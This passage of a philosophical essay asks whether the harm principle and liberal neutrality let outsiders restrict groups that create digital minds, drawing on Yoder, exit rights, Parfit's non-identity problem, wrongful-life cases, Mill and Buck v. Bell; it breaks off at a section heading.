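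In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), by contrast, the Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not make Amish parents send their children to school after the eighth grade. The state required attendance until sixteen, and a local court had fined three fathers five dollars each for keeping their children, aged fourteen and fifteen, at home. The parents believed that high school would draw their children into a worldly life and endanger their salvation. The Supreme Court found that the Amish trained their children well for farm life, and that another year or two of school would add little even for those who later left the community. Nobody had shown that the arrangement harmed the children's health or public safety. The court also gave weight to almost three centuries of Amish practice, and a group newly founded to create minds across a galaxy would have no such history.

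Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part. He agreed with the court about the father of Frieda Yoder, who had testified that her own religious views kept her from going to high school, but nobody had asked the other two children for their views. Douglas wrote that a child might want to be a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer, and would have to break with the Amish to do it. The majority answered that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents, and that the case did not involve a child who wanted to attend school against their wishes. This describes the charges fairly, but it leaves a child who disagrees with no way to be heard unless someone asks.

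Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, treats Yoder as a test case for an idea from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. In his 1980 essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future", Feinberg observed that adults and children share some rights, such as the right not to be assaulted, while only an autonomous adult can exercise others, such as the right to choose a religion. He argued that a child already holds these adult freedoms as "rights-in-trust". Other people must keep them available until the child is old enough to use them, and can violate the right long before then. In an example from Darby (2013), someone who cuts off the legs of an infant who cannot yet walk violates the infant's right to walk down a footpath as an adult. Darby says that because children cannot defend their future interests against their own parents, someone else must, usually the state.

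An education that prepares a child only for an Amish farm also closes off some futures, though much less completely. But every upbringing closes off some. A child who practises the violin for five hours a day will probably not become a gymnast, and nobody has a good way to count the futures each choice leaves open. In *No right to an open future*, Millum finds no compelling argument for a distinctive right of this kind. He thinks its justified parts follow from the child's interests or from other, uncontroversial rights, which would still make it wrong to cut off an infant's legs.

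The right to an open future is harder to apply to a being whose nature someone chose. *Feinberg, Mills, and the Child's Right to an Open Future* notes that people often oppose cloning and the genetic selection of children by citing this right, but disagree about how these practices would threaten it. The infant with no legs has lost a future it would otherwise have had. A digital mind designed to run only on one kind of machine may never have had a more open future to compare with the one it got, so it may be more practical to ask whether the mind can leave.

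### What a mind needs in order to leave

Kukathas would set a low standard for counting someone as free. He describes Fatima, a wife and mother who accepts her role in her village and does not want to live anywhere else. He says she is free because nobody would stop her from leaving, even if she doesn't know that leaving is possible.

Baccarini and Perhat reply with the case of Meliha, who lives in a similar village and finds its customs outrageous. She stays only because she doesn't know that women live differently elsewhere. Nobody coerces her, but she is hardly living by her own conscience. Even if she heard about other communities, the journey would probably kill her, and if she survived it she would lack the skills to live among strangers. Baccarini and Perhat conclude that a member needs accurate information about the alternatives, the ability to judge them and a realistic chance of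 a decent life in at least one of them.

Kukathas can say that every choice means giving something up. An employer who raises your wages gives you more to lose by quitting, and she does nothing wrong. But she does it by improving the job, whereas Meliha's village has made leaving worse by keeping her from learning what she would need to know outside.

A created mind would need the same things, beginning with knowledge, but it may know only what its makers put into it. Nozick describes a milder version of this problem for children in his framework for utopia. He says somebody must make sure that they learn about the range of communities in the world, but their own community may think it important that they never hear of a place a hundred miles away with great sexual freedom. He does not explain how to resolve this conflict. In Alexander's archipelago, UniGov teaches children about the other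 communities even if their own community objects.

The mind must also be able to want to leave, which its makers could prevent by design, and able to leave if it wants to.

Finding somewhere to go may be the hardest part, because it depends on other people. A right to exit any island helps little if all the other islands use their right to exclude. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes a white association that shuns one family and ostracizes any white person who refuses to join in. Each member is only exercising the ordinary freedom to choose their company, but the result could be a stable social order that resembles apartheid, with no real way out for some people. A digital mind would also need someone outside who is willing to keep it running.

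People who want a meaningful exit right disagree about who should provide what people need in order to leave. For modern Western countries, Norton would require an education for everyone and some means of support outside the group. The state need not supply that support itself but should make sure it is available. He also thinks the state should be able to remove a child who cannot make an informed choice and whose parents' care falls below a minimum standard. The philosopher Michael Otsuka, whose proposal Baccarini and Perhat discuss, puts more of the burden on the communities. Under his proposal, even a theocracy would have to educate its young people so that they could choose freely among societies and leave without endangering their wellbeing.

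Baccarini and Perhat doubt that Otsuka's arrangement would last. Leaders of strict communities know that well-educated members may leave or try to change things, so many will avoid the duty, and may do so in good conscience. Only a central authority could make them comply, and the archipelago would then look much like an ordinary liberal state. This is a good objection to Otsuka, but it also supports Kukathas's worry that a serious exit right needs the kind of powerful authority he distrusts.

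The same holds for digital minds. Bostrom and Shulman think society may need something like child protection services for them, and the ability to monitor privately owned computers that could house them. To make inspections less intrusive, they suggest that the inspector could itself be a digital mind. It would have full access to the machines, report whether a crime was taking place and then discard its memories of everything else. This might protect a group's secrets, but the group would no longer decide who enters its allotment.

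### When everybody leaves

An example with numbers makes the burden of exit clearer. Suppose a society's income is ten million rations a year, and one ration keeps one human alive for a year. A million people have 99 per cent of this income, or 9.9 rations each. A small group has the other 100,000 rations and spends them all on running digital minds. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month might keep ten digital minds running for a year. At that rate each ration supports 120 minds, so the group can run 12 million. These minds make up about 92 per cent of the population, although the group that created them has only one per cent of the income. Suppose also that all the minds are free to leave and choose to do so.

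If the society now divides its whole income equally among 13 million residents, each gets about 0.77 of a ration. Each digital mind then has 92 times what it needs to survive, while the humans do not have enough to live on. Shulman and Bostrom raise the same problem for a universal basic income, since an equal payment to everyone would eventually fall below human subsistence. Paying people according to how much they would benefit might be even worse for humans, because money that buys a human an extra day could buy a digital mind a year.

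Outsiders might promise only to keep the leavers alive. Supporting the first 12 million would take 100,000 rations a year, a small part of the 8.9 million the outsiders have left each year after feeding themselves. But the group still has its allotment, and its machines are now empty. Suppose it refills them every month, and each batch of new minds leaves after a month. The outsiders would then have to provide 1.2 million more rations each year than the year before, and their surplus would run out in about seven and a half years. This calculation leaves out economic growth and the resources needed to make each mind. Even with those included, a generous exit right would encourage the group to create more minds, because other people would support them after the first month.

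The obvious remedy is to make the creators support the minds they create. Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if human beings could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. They think societies would probably restrict reproduction, either by making prospective parents post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs or by issuing permits under a quota. In the example, the group could be required to set aside 1/120 of a ration a year for every mind it makes, for as long as that mind lives. It could then never have more than 12 million living minds to support, including those that have left, and outsiders would not have to provide for any of them.

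A bond would solve most of the financial problem, but outsiders would have to be able to stop anyone who created minds without posting one. The group would therefore need permission before creating anybody, even if it meant to treat every mind well. This is close to the strong conclusion that no creation is a private matter, although the reason here is the cost to other people. A group that could prove it had the money might meet the requirement easily.

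Political power would still be a problem. If the leavers became citizens with equal votes, 12 million of them could outvote a million humans and rewrite property laws. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a rule that humans who could duplicate themselves must share their own voting power with their copies. A similar rule here would stop the group from creating a majority, but it would also leave each new mind with a tiny fraction of a vote because of what its makers had done. If the minds escaped one community only to become second-class members of another, they might not have the decent life elsewhere that Baccarini and Perhat's standard requires.

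Few of these difficulties arise with ordinary families. Human beings have children slowly and at great expense, and usually love them, so neighbours can leave most parents alone. Bostrom and Shulman point out that profit-seeking firms and states that create digital minds may lack this attachment. They think regulation will be necessary to prevent the creation of digital minds whose lives are not good enough, and that a universal safety net would require limits on reproduction in the short run rather than the very long run.

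## The reply from the harm principle

A group that sets aside enough money to support every mind it creates costs its neighbours nothing, so they need another reason to interfere. Under the harm principle, that reason has to be harm to someone, most obviously the minds themselves. The group can reply that to harm someone is to make them worse off than they would otherwise have been, and that these minds would otherwise not have existed. On this view, creating them does them no harm as long as their lives are worth living, so outsiders have no ground for stopping it.

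This answer works as well for a lone owner as for a family or a church, because it does not rely on parental authority or freedom of association. The group can also accept that a created being's interests count as much as anyone's, and deny only that creating the being sets those interests back.

### Children who would have been someone else

Derek Parfit developed the puzzle behind this answer, which he called the non-identity problem, in chapter 16 of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of us grew from one egg and one sperm cell, so if our parents had conceived a few months later, they would almost certainly have had a different child. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, even a split-second delay would probably have changed which sperm cell reached the egg. Parfit asks how many people could truly claim that they would have been born even if nobody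 had invented railways and motor cars.

In one of Parfit's cases, a fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a child. Most people think she should wait, for the child's sake. But if she waits several years, she will have a child from a different egg, and the child she could have had now will never exist. Parfit makes the same point about a community that uses up its natural resources, so that people live slightly better for two centuries and much worse afterwards. By then, the choice has affected who met whom and when they had children, so the people who are living much worse would not have existed if the community had conserved its resources. If their lives are worth living, the choice was not worse for them.

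If we also assume that whatever is bad must be bad for someone, it follows that neither the girl nor the community did anything wrong, which is very hard to believe about the community. Parfit concluded that this assumption is mistaken. A choice can be worse because the people who result from it live less well than other people would have, even though it is worse for nobody.

A defender of live and let live can agree with Parfit about this. The harm principle limits only the use of force. If someone acts wrongly without harming anyone, outsiders may criticise her or refuse to help, but they may not compel her. If outsiders were allowed to use force whenever a group produced less good than it might have, they would also be allowed to confiscate the metal from Carlsmith's paperclip-makers. So one can accept the reply without approving of what the group creates. The reply rests on the comparative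 account of harm, on which an act harms someone only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

### A slave who is glad to be alive

Gregory Kavka, in *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982), gave a crueller version of the puzzle. A wealthy man offers a couple $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as his slave. In the version in *The Ethics of Procreation* (2010), a blog post, the couple want the money for a yacht, and they know they can't back out once they sign. The master turns out to be fairly enlightened. The child grows up with a life worth living and does not wish he had never been born.

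Suppose we measure wellbeing on a scale where zero marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. The slave's life contains 40 units of good and 30 of bad, a net of +10. If the couple refused the contract and had a child later, that child would grow up free, with 70 units of good and 10 of bad, a net of +60.

| The couple's choice | The slave child | The free child |
|---|---|---|
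| Sign the contract | +10 | Does not exist |
| Refuse, and have a child later | Does not exist | +60 |
| Refuse, and stay childless | Does not exist | Does not exist |

The slave, at 10, could never have had the free child's life, at 60, and the free child never existed to lose anything, so the couple's greed deprived no child of the difference of 50. If we count non-existence as zero, the slave is 10 better off for existing. Kavka thinks the couple's behaviour is outrageous, and almost everyone agrees, but on the comparative account they harmed nobody.

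The philosopher David Boonin accepts the result and argues in *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People* (2014) that such choices are not wrong, provided the life in question isn't worse than no life at all. He thinks our outrage comes from habit. When people are badly off, someone or something has usually made them worse off, and we find it hard to keep in mind that the slave child is an exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that philosophers have clearly understood the distinction since Parfit and still think that the community in his example acted wrongly. This is a fair point, though people who have studied a case for decades can also share a bias.

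Boonin's conclusion depends heavily on the contract being irrevocable. If the couple could revoke it, they would have another choice to make when the baby arrived. The child would then exist, and handing him over might take him from +60 to +10, which is harm in the ordinary comparative sense. The master makes a similar choice each day he does not free the boy. An outsider could accept the whole argument about creation and still step in just after the birth. Mill would not have enforced the contract at all. He notes that the law does not hold people to agreements that violate the rights of third parties, and he would not let even an adult sell himself into slavery, because that would destroy the liberty that gives us reason to respect his choices.

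If outsiders reliably freed such children at birth, no buyer would pay and no couple would conceive one. Nobody would have a complaint, since a child who never exists loses nothing. The reply therefore offers very little to someone who wants slaves. The reply matters more when the hardship is part of the being's nature and later help cannot remove it, as with an incurable hereditary illness.

Digital minds complicate this because they don't grow from eggs and sperm. If a group could have run the same program in kinder surroundings, perhaps the same mind could have lived at +60, and the group harmed it by starting it at +10. That depends on what makes a digital mind the same one, which nobody has settled. The philosopher David Heyd would apparently deny the harm either way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view, makers do not make a being worse off if they could also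 have chosen not to create it, even when they could have given that same being a better life. Boonin's argument covers only hardship that the being could not have existed without. Heyd's view is harder to believe because it would allow makers much more freedom.

### Lives worse than nothing

Most defenders of the reply concede that creating a being whose life would come to −20 leaves it worse off than never existing, and that others may use force to prevent this. The argument therefore doesn't protect anyone who would create a galaxy of minds in agony. Sometimes a remedy could also come after creation. McMahan, in *Compensation for Wrongful Life*, considers children whose lives are not worth living but whose conditions someone could improve. Outsiders might then insist that the makers pay for the improvement, and also stop them from creating more such lives.

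The concession requires us to compare existing with not existing. Heyd thinks such comparisons make no sense, because somebody who never exists has no level of wellbeing, not even zero. He therefore holds that creating a person does not harm that person, however dreadful the life. He considers such choices neither wrong nor permissible, because they fall outside ordinary ethics. A defender of live and let live who wants the harm principle to cover torture from the first moment of a being's existence has to reject this and say that a life can at least be worse than none.

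In *Harm to Others* (1984), Joel Feinberg, who also wrote about the child's right to an open future, defined harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interests. On his account, a child could complain of its own birth only if it would be rational to prefer never having existed, as when disease has doomed the child's most basic interests from the start. In *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?* (1994), Steinbock and McClamrock conclude that real cases rarely meet this standard. They propose a principle of parental responsibility as another basis for judging it wrong to have children in extremely adverse circumstances.

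Courts have faced the same question in "wrongful life" lawsuits, in which a child claims to have been born because of someone's negligence. In September 1976, James and Donna Turpin took Hope, then their only daughter, for a hearing test in Fresno, California. According to their complaint, the specialist, Adam Sortini, wrongly found her hearing normal. Hope was totally deaf from a hereditary condition that her parents' later children would probably share. The Turpins learned this in October 1977, two months after the birth of their second daughter, Joy, who was also deaf. They said they would not have conceived Joy if they had known.

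In *Turpin v. Sortini* (Supreme Court of California, 1982), Joy claimed damages for losing the chance to be born able to hear. The majority answered that she never had that chance. If a doctor's mistake during pregnancy had made her deaf, she could have sued, because careful treatment would have preserved her hearing. But if Sortini had done his job properly, she would not have been born.

Other courts had rejected such claims, reasoning that life is always preferable to non-existence. The California majority disagreed, noting that the state already let terminally ill adults refuse life-sustaining treatment, partly to spare them pain. The majority thought a jury would be very unlikely to find deafness worse than never being born, but it did not extend this view to every hereditary disease. But it refused Joy general damages for her suffering because it held that nobody could rationally compare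 an impaired life with no life or put a price on the difference.

The majority did let Joy claim the extra cost of teaching, training and hearing equipment. Laufer, in a casenote on *Turpin v. Sortini*, describes the decision as the first by a state's highest court to allow a wrongful life action. Justice Mosk dissented because he saw no principle that allowed one kind of damages and ruled out the other. He had a point, since without the negligence Joy would have avoided the special expenses only by never existing. The majority's answer was that being alive gives her pleasures that can be weighed against her pain, but doesn't give her money for a hearing aid.

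If the decision were applied to a group that makes minds with special needs, outsiders could make the group pay for those needs without first proving that the minds would be better off not existing. But California was unwilling to put such a burden on parents. A law that took effect a few months before the decision barred claims against them for conceiving a child or allowing it to be born, so Joy could sue the man who tested her sister but not her own parents.

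### Gold from a passing plane

Seana Shiffrin challenges the comparative account itself in *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999). She imagines a rich man who wants to share his wealth with people on a neighbouring island. He cannot visit them or send a message, so he flies over and drops gold bars, each worth millions of dollars. He tries not to hit anyone, but one bar breaks an islander's arm. The islander keeps the gold and may well admit that he is better off overall, but Shiffrin holds that the rich man has still harmed him.

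If this is right, harm need not be comparative. A broken arm is a harm because of what it is like to have one, whatever else came with it. Shiffrin adds that preventing a greater harm can justify inflicting a lesser one on someone without consent, but giving him a benefit he did not need generally can't. A rescuer may break an unconscious person's arm to pull him from a wreck, because this saves him from something worse. She may not break it to give him a better memory, even if the better memory is worth more to him than an unbroken arm.

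Creating someone looks more like dropping gold than like a rescue, because a being that does not yet exist has nothing to be rescued from. Its makers give it the 40 good units of the slave's life but also impose the 30 bad ones, and they cannot ask for its consent first. Shiffrin can therefore explain what is wrong with Kavka's contract without denying that the boy is glad to be alive.

The gold bar example may not prove as much as she needs. The islander had a sound arm before the bar fell, so his complaint could be that he is now worse off in that respect. A created being has no earlier condition to compare. The islander's complaint could also rest on his right not to have people drop things on him. The example shows that a benefit doesn't cancel an injury to someone who already exists, but she needs further argument to show that the same is true when someone is brought into existence.

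Elizabeth Harman defends non-comparative harm more directly in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?* (2004) and later work. She lists some conditions that are bad for anyone: pain, mental or physical discomfort, disease, deformity, disability and death. Causing someone to be in one of these conditions harms that person, even if the person would not otherwise have existed. Good things in the same life may sometimes justify the harm, but not if the agent could have produced similar benefits without it, even for a different person. Since the couple could have had the free child, the 40 units of good in the slave's life do not justify the 30 units of bad.

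That condition keeps Harman from condemning most parents, since every child they could have would feel some pain and eventually die. The list is harder to defend. A surgeon who opens a patient's chest to save his life causes pain and discomfort, but it sounds strange to say she has harmed him when the operation leaves him as well off as he could be. Parfit doubted that such harm would be harm in a morally relevant sense. But even people who reject Harman's use of "harm" have to count pain when judging whether a life is worth living.

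Whether creators harm the being they create may also depend on what they cause. Matthew Hanser, in *Harming and Procreating*, supposes that to harm someone is to stand in the right relation to that person's suffering a harm. He thinks this can explain how people who choose a risky energy policy harm those whom radiation later injures, and he asks whether it also shows that parents harm a disabled child by conceiving it when they could easily have conceived a different child. The radiation injures people who were already alive, whereas the parents only created a child who has the disability. A group that builds a mind and then hurts it is like the energy planners, and one that builds a mind whose design includes chronic pain may be closer to the parents.

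Other philosophers avoid lists by setting a threshold. On Eduardo Rivera-López's account, creating a child harms it if the child's quality of life falls below some normal level. If the threshold is +20, only the slave child falls below it. Bonnie Steinbock holds that creating a child wrongs it, rather than harms it, unless its life holds a reasonable promise of the things that make human lives good, such as pleasure, learning and relationships. People with different values will disagree about where to set the threshold. A mind that feels only bliss would score very high on the utilitarians' scale but fail Steinbock's standard, because it never learns anything and has no relationships.

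### Whether parents harm their children too

Shiffrin's argument applies almost unchanged to human parents. Every child will be ill, grieve and die. Conceiving the child did not save it from anything worse, and it did not agree to be conceived. Shiffrin does not conclude that having children is always wrong, but she thinks it is less innocent than people suppose and that parents may owe more for the burdens they impose. K. Lindsey Chambers, in *A Non-Solution to the Non-Identity Problem*, likewise remarks that a view based on harm need not imply that people should stop having children, though it casts doubt on the idea that life is a gift.

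David Benatar does accept that conclusion. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argues that coming into existence is always a harm. His main argument compares existing with never existing. If a person exists, their pain is bad and their pleasure is good. If they never exist, the absence of pain is good even though nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure is not bad, because nobody misses it. For the free child at +60, never existing avoids 10 units of pain, which is an advantage, and forgoes 70 units of pleasure, which is not a disadvantage. By this argument, never existing is better than any life that contains pain. Benatar accepts that this includes a life of perfect bliss apart from one pinprick.

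Most people see a duty not to create someone who will be miserable, but no duty to create someone who will be happy. He can cite this in support of his two judgements about absence, which would explain it. The obvious objection is that he treats the two absences differently without enough reason. If missing pleasure is not bad because nobody exists to lack it, then missing pain should not be good, for the same reason.

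If Benatar is right, the majority in the Milky Way harms every child it has, so the harm principle no longer separates the utilitarians from their neighbours. The principle still would not require anyone to stop them all, because Mill held that harm to others is necessary but not always sufficient to justify interference. Enforcing a ban on having children would itself do terrible harm, and Benatar doesn't call on governments to impose one.

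### Rights that a good life does not cancel

In *The Non-Identity Problem* (1986), James Woodward argues that the wrong in Kavka's case is a violation of the child's rights rather than a harm to his wellbeing. He borrows the example of an airline clerk who refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of Smith's race. The plane crashes and everyone aboard dies, so the refusal saves Smith's life, but it still violates his right not to suffer racial discrimination. Similarly, everyone has a right not to be a slave, and the couple violated that right by conceiving their child under a contract that made his slavery certain.

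The philosopher David Archard sets out the reasoning in *Wrongful Life* (2004). I violate a child's right to something if I knowingly and avoidably put her in a situation where she cannot enjoy it. Creating a child who I know will be unable to enjoy it puts her in such a situation, so I violate her right by creating her.

In the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill says that people must not injure certain interests of others that "ought to be considered as rights". An outsider who acts to protect a created being's rights can therefore claim to follow Mill's harm principle, even if the being is no worse off.

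The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several difficulties. Parfit doubted that a violation matters if the person is glad of it. A surgeon may cut open an unconscious patient who urgently needs heart surgery because we can assume he would consent, and perhaps we can assume the same of the slave child. David Velleman replies that a child who is glad to have been born has not thereby waived his birthright. It is hard to say how much weight such gladness deserves, especially when the makers also chose the child's attitudes.

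The argument also condemns too many people. By Archard's reasoning, an enslaved couple with no means of escape who have a child, knowing that it will be a slave, violate its rights just as Kavka's couple do. Yet few people would blame them. Hallie Liberto suggests that the difference is exploitation. Kavka's couple treat their child unfairly for $50,000, whereas the enslaved couple gain nothing from their child's enslavement. This distinction gives outsiders a good reason to look at the motives of anyone who creates beings for use. But it is little help in judging a group that creates badly off minds out of religious duty and makes no profit from them.

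Finally, the makers have rights too. A deaf couple who want to have a deaf child may say they are exercising their freedom to procreate. A society that recognises both sets of rights has to decide which takes priority, and it can't settle that by appealing to rights in general.

### Mill on causing existence

Anyone who gives the reply in Mill's name has to deal with his own view of creating people. In the fifth chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill calls causing the existence of a human being "one of the most responsible actions in the range of human life". He says it is a crime against that being to create it unless it will have at least the ordinary chances of a desirable existence.

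Mill's standard is higher than a life barely worth living. Kavka's slave has a life he values, but he did not start with the ordinary chances of a desirable one. Mill thought that parents could wrong a child by creating it in such conditions, and he did not ask whether the child would otherwise have existed. He was writing more than a century before *Reasons and Persons* and may not have noticed the puzzle. He is therefore a weak authority against the comparative account, but that account is still an addition to his principle, because he did not apply the principle this way.

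Because Mill's test refers to "chances", parents who take reasonable care commit no crime against a child who turns out very unlucky, while a reckless couple do wrong even if their child thrives. Suppose a group makes a million minds, each with a 99 per cent chance of a life at +60 and a 1 per cent chance of one at −20. About 10,000 of them will have lives worse than nothing. On the comparative account, the group harms those 10,000. Whether it commits Mill's crime against any of them depends on whether a 1 per cent risk of misery is higher than the ordinary risk, and it may be no higher than the risk human children face.

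Mill also discusses laws in many Continental European countries of his time that forbade couples to marry unless they could show they had the means to support a family. He held that such laws "do not exceed the legitimate powers of the state". In his view, whether they were wise depended on local circumstances, but they did not violate liberty, because they prevented an act that injures others. The injuries he had in mind were wretchedness for the children and, in an overcrowded country, lower wages for everyone who works for a living.

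This follows from a distinction Mill draws earlier in the chapter. He holds that people may do as they please in matters that concern only themselves, but are wrong to claim the same freedom when deciding for someone else, as if that person's life were their own. By Mill's reasoning, a group makes the same mistake when it calls creating minds a private use of its allotment.

The marriage laws remain a poor model. They treated poverty as evidence that a child would be miserable, although many poor children have good lives, and they stopped weddings rather than births. If a state wants to protect children from destitution, feeding them is usually kinder than forbidding their parents to marry. Mill's argument is more persuasive where the created being's prospects really are bad and nobody can improve them afterwards.

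### Which creations the principle covers

The table shows how each view treats the creation of three beings: one whose life comes to −20, Kavka's slave child at +10 and the free child at +60. It covers only the act of creation. Once the slave child exists, an outsider can object to his slavery on any of these views.

| View | Life at −20 | Slave child at +10 | Free child at +60 |
|---|---|---|---|
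| Comparative harm (Feinberg, Boonin) | Harm | No harm | No harm |
| Heyd | No harm | No harm | No harm |
| Threshold at +20 | Harm | Harm | No harm |
| Harman | Harm | Harm, and unjustified if the couple could have had a free child | Harm, usually justified |
| Shiffrin | Harm | Harm | Harm, for which the parents may owe something |
| Woodward | Probably violates a right | Violates a right | No violation |
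| Mill | A crime against the child | Probably the same | No crime |
| Benatar | Harm | Harm | Harm |

Only Heyd's view would protect someone who creates a life of misery, and it does so by giving up the comparison that the rest of the reply depends on. If every birth is a harm, outsiders can't use harm to decide which creations to stop. The serious dispute is about the views in the middle column. The comparative account is the clearest of these and the hardest to bend to an outsider's tastes, but anyone who holds it has to say that the couple did their son no harm by conceiving him for sale. Someone who holds Harman's, Woodward's or a threshold account can say that the couple harmed him and still leave most parents alone. But outsiders then have to decide which conditions are bad, which rights count or how good a life must be, and the group whose creations they are judging may disagree.

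The utilitarians in the distant galaxies might be surprisingly easy to defend on most of these views. Suppose they learned to make minds that feel intense pleasure, never suffer and never die. Benatar, who objects to creating a life that contains even a single pinprick, would have no objection, and these minds would suffer none of the harms on Harman's list. It would be harder to defend the majority's decision to have children, who get sick and injured.

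## The reply from liberal neutrality, and who counts as a third party

A group with unusual values can reject its neighbours' standard for a good life. Suppose one community creates minds that do nothing but contemplate mathematics, while its neighbours think a good life needs friends. If the neighbours require every new mind to be capable of friendship, they close the community down. If they require only that each mind feel more pleasure than pain, the community can carry on, but a group that admires struggle and creates minds that try hard and usually fail may have to stop. A ban on creating anyone suits only people who see no value in new lives.

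Defenders of live and let live argue from such cases that any common rule on creation imposes one value system's answer on the rest, because value systems disagree about what makes a life worth creating. Liberal neutrality forbids that, they say, so each group should apply its own standard inside its own allotment. On this view, a group doesn't have to prove that the minds it creates are unharmed, only that its neighbours are judging harm by a standard it has no reason to share.

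This is least convincing for minds in agony, because even people with very different values agree that agony is bad for whoever is in it. It is much more convincing for lives that some people admire and others pity.

### Robertson's presumption

The legal scholar John Robertson made a well-known case for leaving reproductive decisions to the people who want to reproduce. Rao (1995), reviewing his book *Children of Choice* (1994), identifies its unifying principle as the presumptive primacy of procreative liberty. According to *Pushing the boundaries*, an article on womb transplants, Robertson defines that liberty as the freedom to have children or avoid having them. He thinks people with different values can accept procreative liberty. Those who prize individual autonomy can respect it because reproduction is central to a person's identity, and those who prize community and family can do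 so because they think marriage exists for having and raising children.

Robertson allows the presumption to be overcome only by substantial harm to tangible interests, so an onlooker's dismay isn't enough. The bioethicist John Harris also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict reproduction. *Reconceiving Reproduction* reports that he demands a high probability of major harm to the potential children. In *Assisting Reproduction, Choosing Genes, and the Scope of Reproductive Freedom* (2008), Robertson distinguishes infringing a liberty from violating it. A state that restricts reproduction infringes the liberty, but violates it only if the opposing interests are too weak to justify the restriction. He finds the worries that genetic selection would turn children into commodities, increase inequality and change the family too weak, even together, to justify banning most such selection.

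Robertson's example of deaf parents shows how the presumption works when people disagree about a value. According to *Custom-made Kids Likely in the Future, Robertson Predicts*, a University of Virginia School of Law report, he suggested that deaf parents might want to silence the genes for hearing so they could raise a child in their own culture. A hearing official may regard deafness as an injury, while the parents regard it as part of their heritage, and a neutral state has no obvious way to choose between these views.

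Joy Turpin could never have been born able to hear, but a child made deaf by altering an embryo's genes might otherwise have been the same child with normal hearing. That child can complain of an ordinary loss, and the parents can't answer the complaint by appealing to respect for their culture.

Robertson's reasons also apply better to some creators than to others. Having a child can give meaning to a person's life, and perhaps filling a galaxy with happy minds would do the same for a devoted utilitarian. But a company that runs a million minds to answer letters can't plausibly claim that its identity or dignity is at stake.

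### Carrie Buck and the chicken thief

People who distrust a common rule on creation can point to what governments have done when they judged which lives should exist. In the early twentieth century, many American states passed laws to sterilise people officials considered unfit to have children.

Carrie Buck was eighteen and an inmate of Virginia's State Colony for Epileptics and Feeble Minded when her case first came to trial in 1924. Officials described Buck, her mother and her baby daughter as feeble-minded, and a new state law allowed the colony's superintendent to have her sterilised after a hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order in *Buck v. Bell* (1927). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that a country that can ask its best citizens to die for it can ask a smaller sacrifice of people who drain its strength, and that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad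 enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes. "Three generations of imbeciles are enough," he wrote, and only one justice dissented.

Historians later found that Buck's daughter, who died at eight, had been on her school's honour roll. According to Teaching American History's introduction to the case, American states sterilised almost 70,000 people, about 20,000 of them in California.

Fifteen years later, in *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), the court considered a law that allowed the state to sterilise people with three convictions for felonies "involving moral turpitude". Skinner had one conviction for stealing chickens and two for armed robbery. The law exempted embezzlement, so a stranger who repeatedly took more than $20 from a shop's till could lose the ability to have children, while a clerk who took the same money could not. The court struck the law down because it treated equally serious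 crimes so differently. Justice Douglas, who would later ask in the Yoder case what the Amish children wanted, wrote the opinion. He called procreation one of the basic civil rights, and he warned that in reckless hands the power to sterilise could make groups that the dominant group dislikes "wither and disappear".

The victory was narrower than that language suggests. Douglas distinguished Buck's case and did not overrule it. Chief Justice Stone objected mainly that Skinner never had a hearing on whether his criminal tendencies were inheritable, and accepted that a state could sterilise people after a proper inquiry. Robertson notes that the court has never overruled *Buck*, although he thinks it would probably decide the case differently today.

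These cases are a serious warning to anyone who wants to license the creation of minds. Adherents of a dominant value system could use that power to make rival systems die out by refusing their applications, without touching any living member. But the cases don't show that outsiders should never protect created beings. Holmes was mainly concerned with the burden on everyone else and gave little thought to what life would be like for Buck's future children. Oklahoma wanted to prevent crime. Neither state complained as a third party on behalf of a child whose life would be miserable. Both also proposed to operate on someone against their will, whereas refusing to let a group run a program doesn't interfere with anyone's body.

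### Choosing for somebody else

The main rejoinder uses Mill's distinction between deciding for oneself and deciding for someone else. Neutrality protects only the first. A state should let a woman become a nun even if most citizens think she is wasting her life, because it is her life. But if she creates a mind that can only ever be a nun, she has decided how someone else will live.

Dillard (2010), in *Future Children as Property*, makes a similar complaint about the law since *Skinner*. He argues that by expanding the right to procreate, courts have weakened the public norms that might have secured good circumstances for future children, and so have reduced those children's autonomy. A neutral state can't leave everyone free, since the freedom it gives the maker may limit the freedom of the being the maker creates.

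One can be neutral about why people create new beings while still protecting the beings they create. In *Do Motives Matter?*, Lecce and Magnusson imagine a couple, Alan and Brenda, whose son Charlie is dying of leukaemia. No donor is available, so they want to use IVF and genetic testing to have another child who can give Charlie bone marrow and perhaps, later, a kidney. They need approval from a public health board, and some of its members dislike the idea of creating one child to save another.

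Lecce and Magnusson think the board may not refuse for that reason. People have children to obey God, to pass on their genes, to continue a culture or to love someone, and these motives belong to conceptions of the good life about which citizens reasonably disagree. The board may consider the couple's motives only as evidence of what they will do. If they plan to operate on the child without its consent, the child's right to bodily integrity is at risk and the state may step in. The state could also allow the birth and announce in advance that doctors may not carry out the operation.

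Under this approach, a group could create minds to glorify God or to keep its accounts, provided the minds received everything that justice entitles them to. It is hard to say what those entitlements are. For human children, Lecce and Magnusson suppose for the sake of argument that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child sets the standard. Neutral lists of entitlements tend to consist of things useful for almost any plan of life, such as liberty and income. A mind that feels constant bliss and wants nothing else has no use for either, so we can't use such a list to judge whether its makers have treated it fairly.

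Lecce and Magnusson also defend a stronger version, which lets the state act when a motive undermines a basic liberal value, even if no one's rights are violated. Their example is sex-selective abortion by parents who want only a boy. A majority could use this version against many kinds of created mind, including any made to be obedient, so it protects minorities much less.

### Parents who may not baptise

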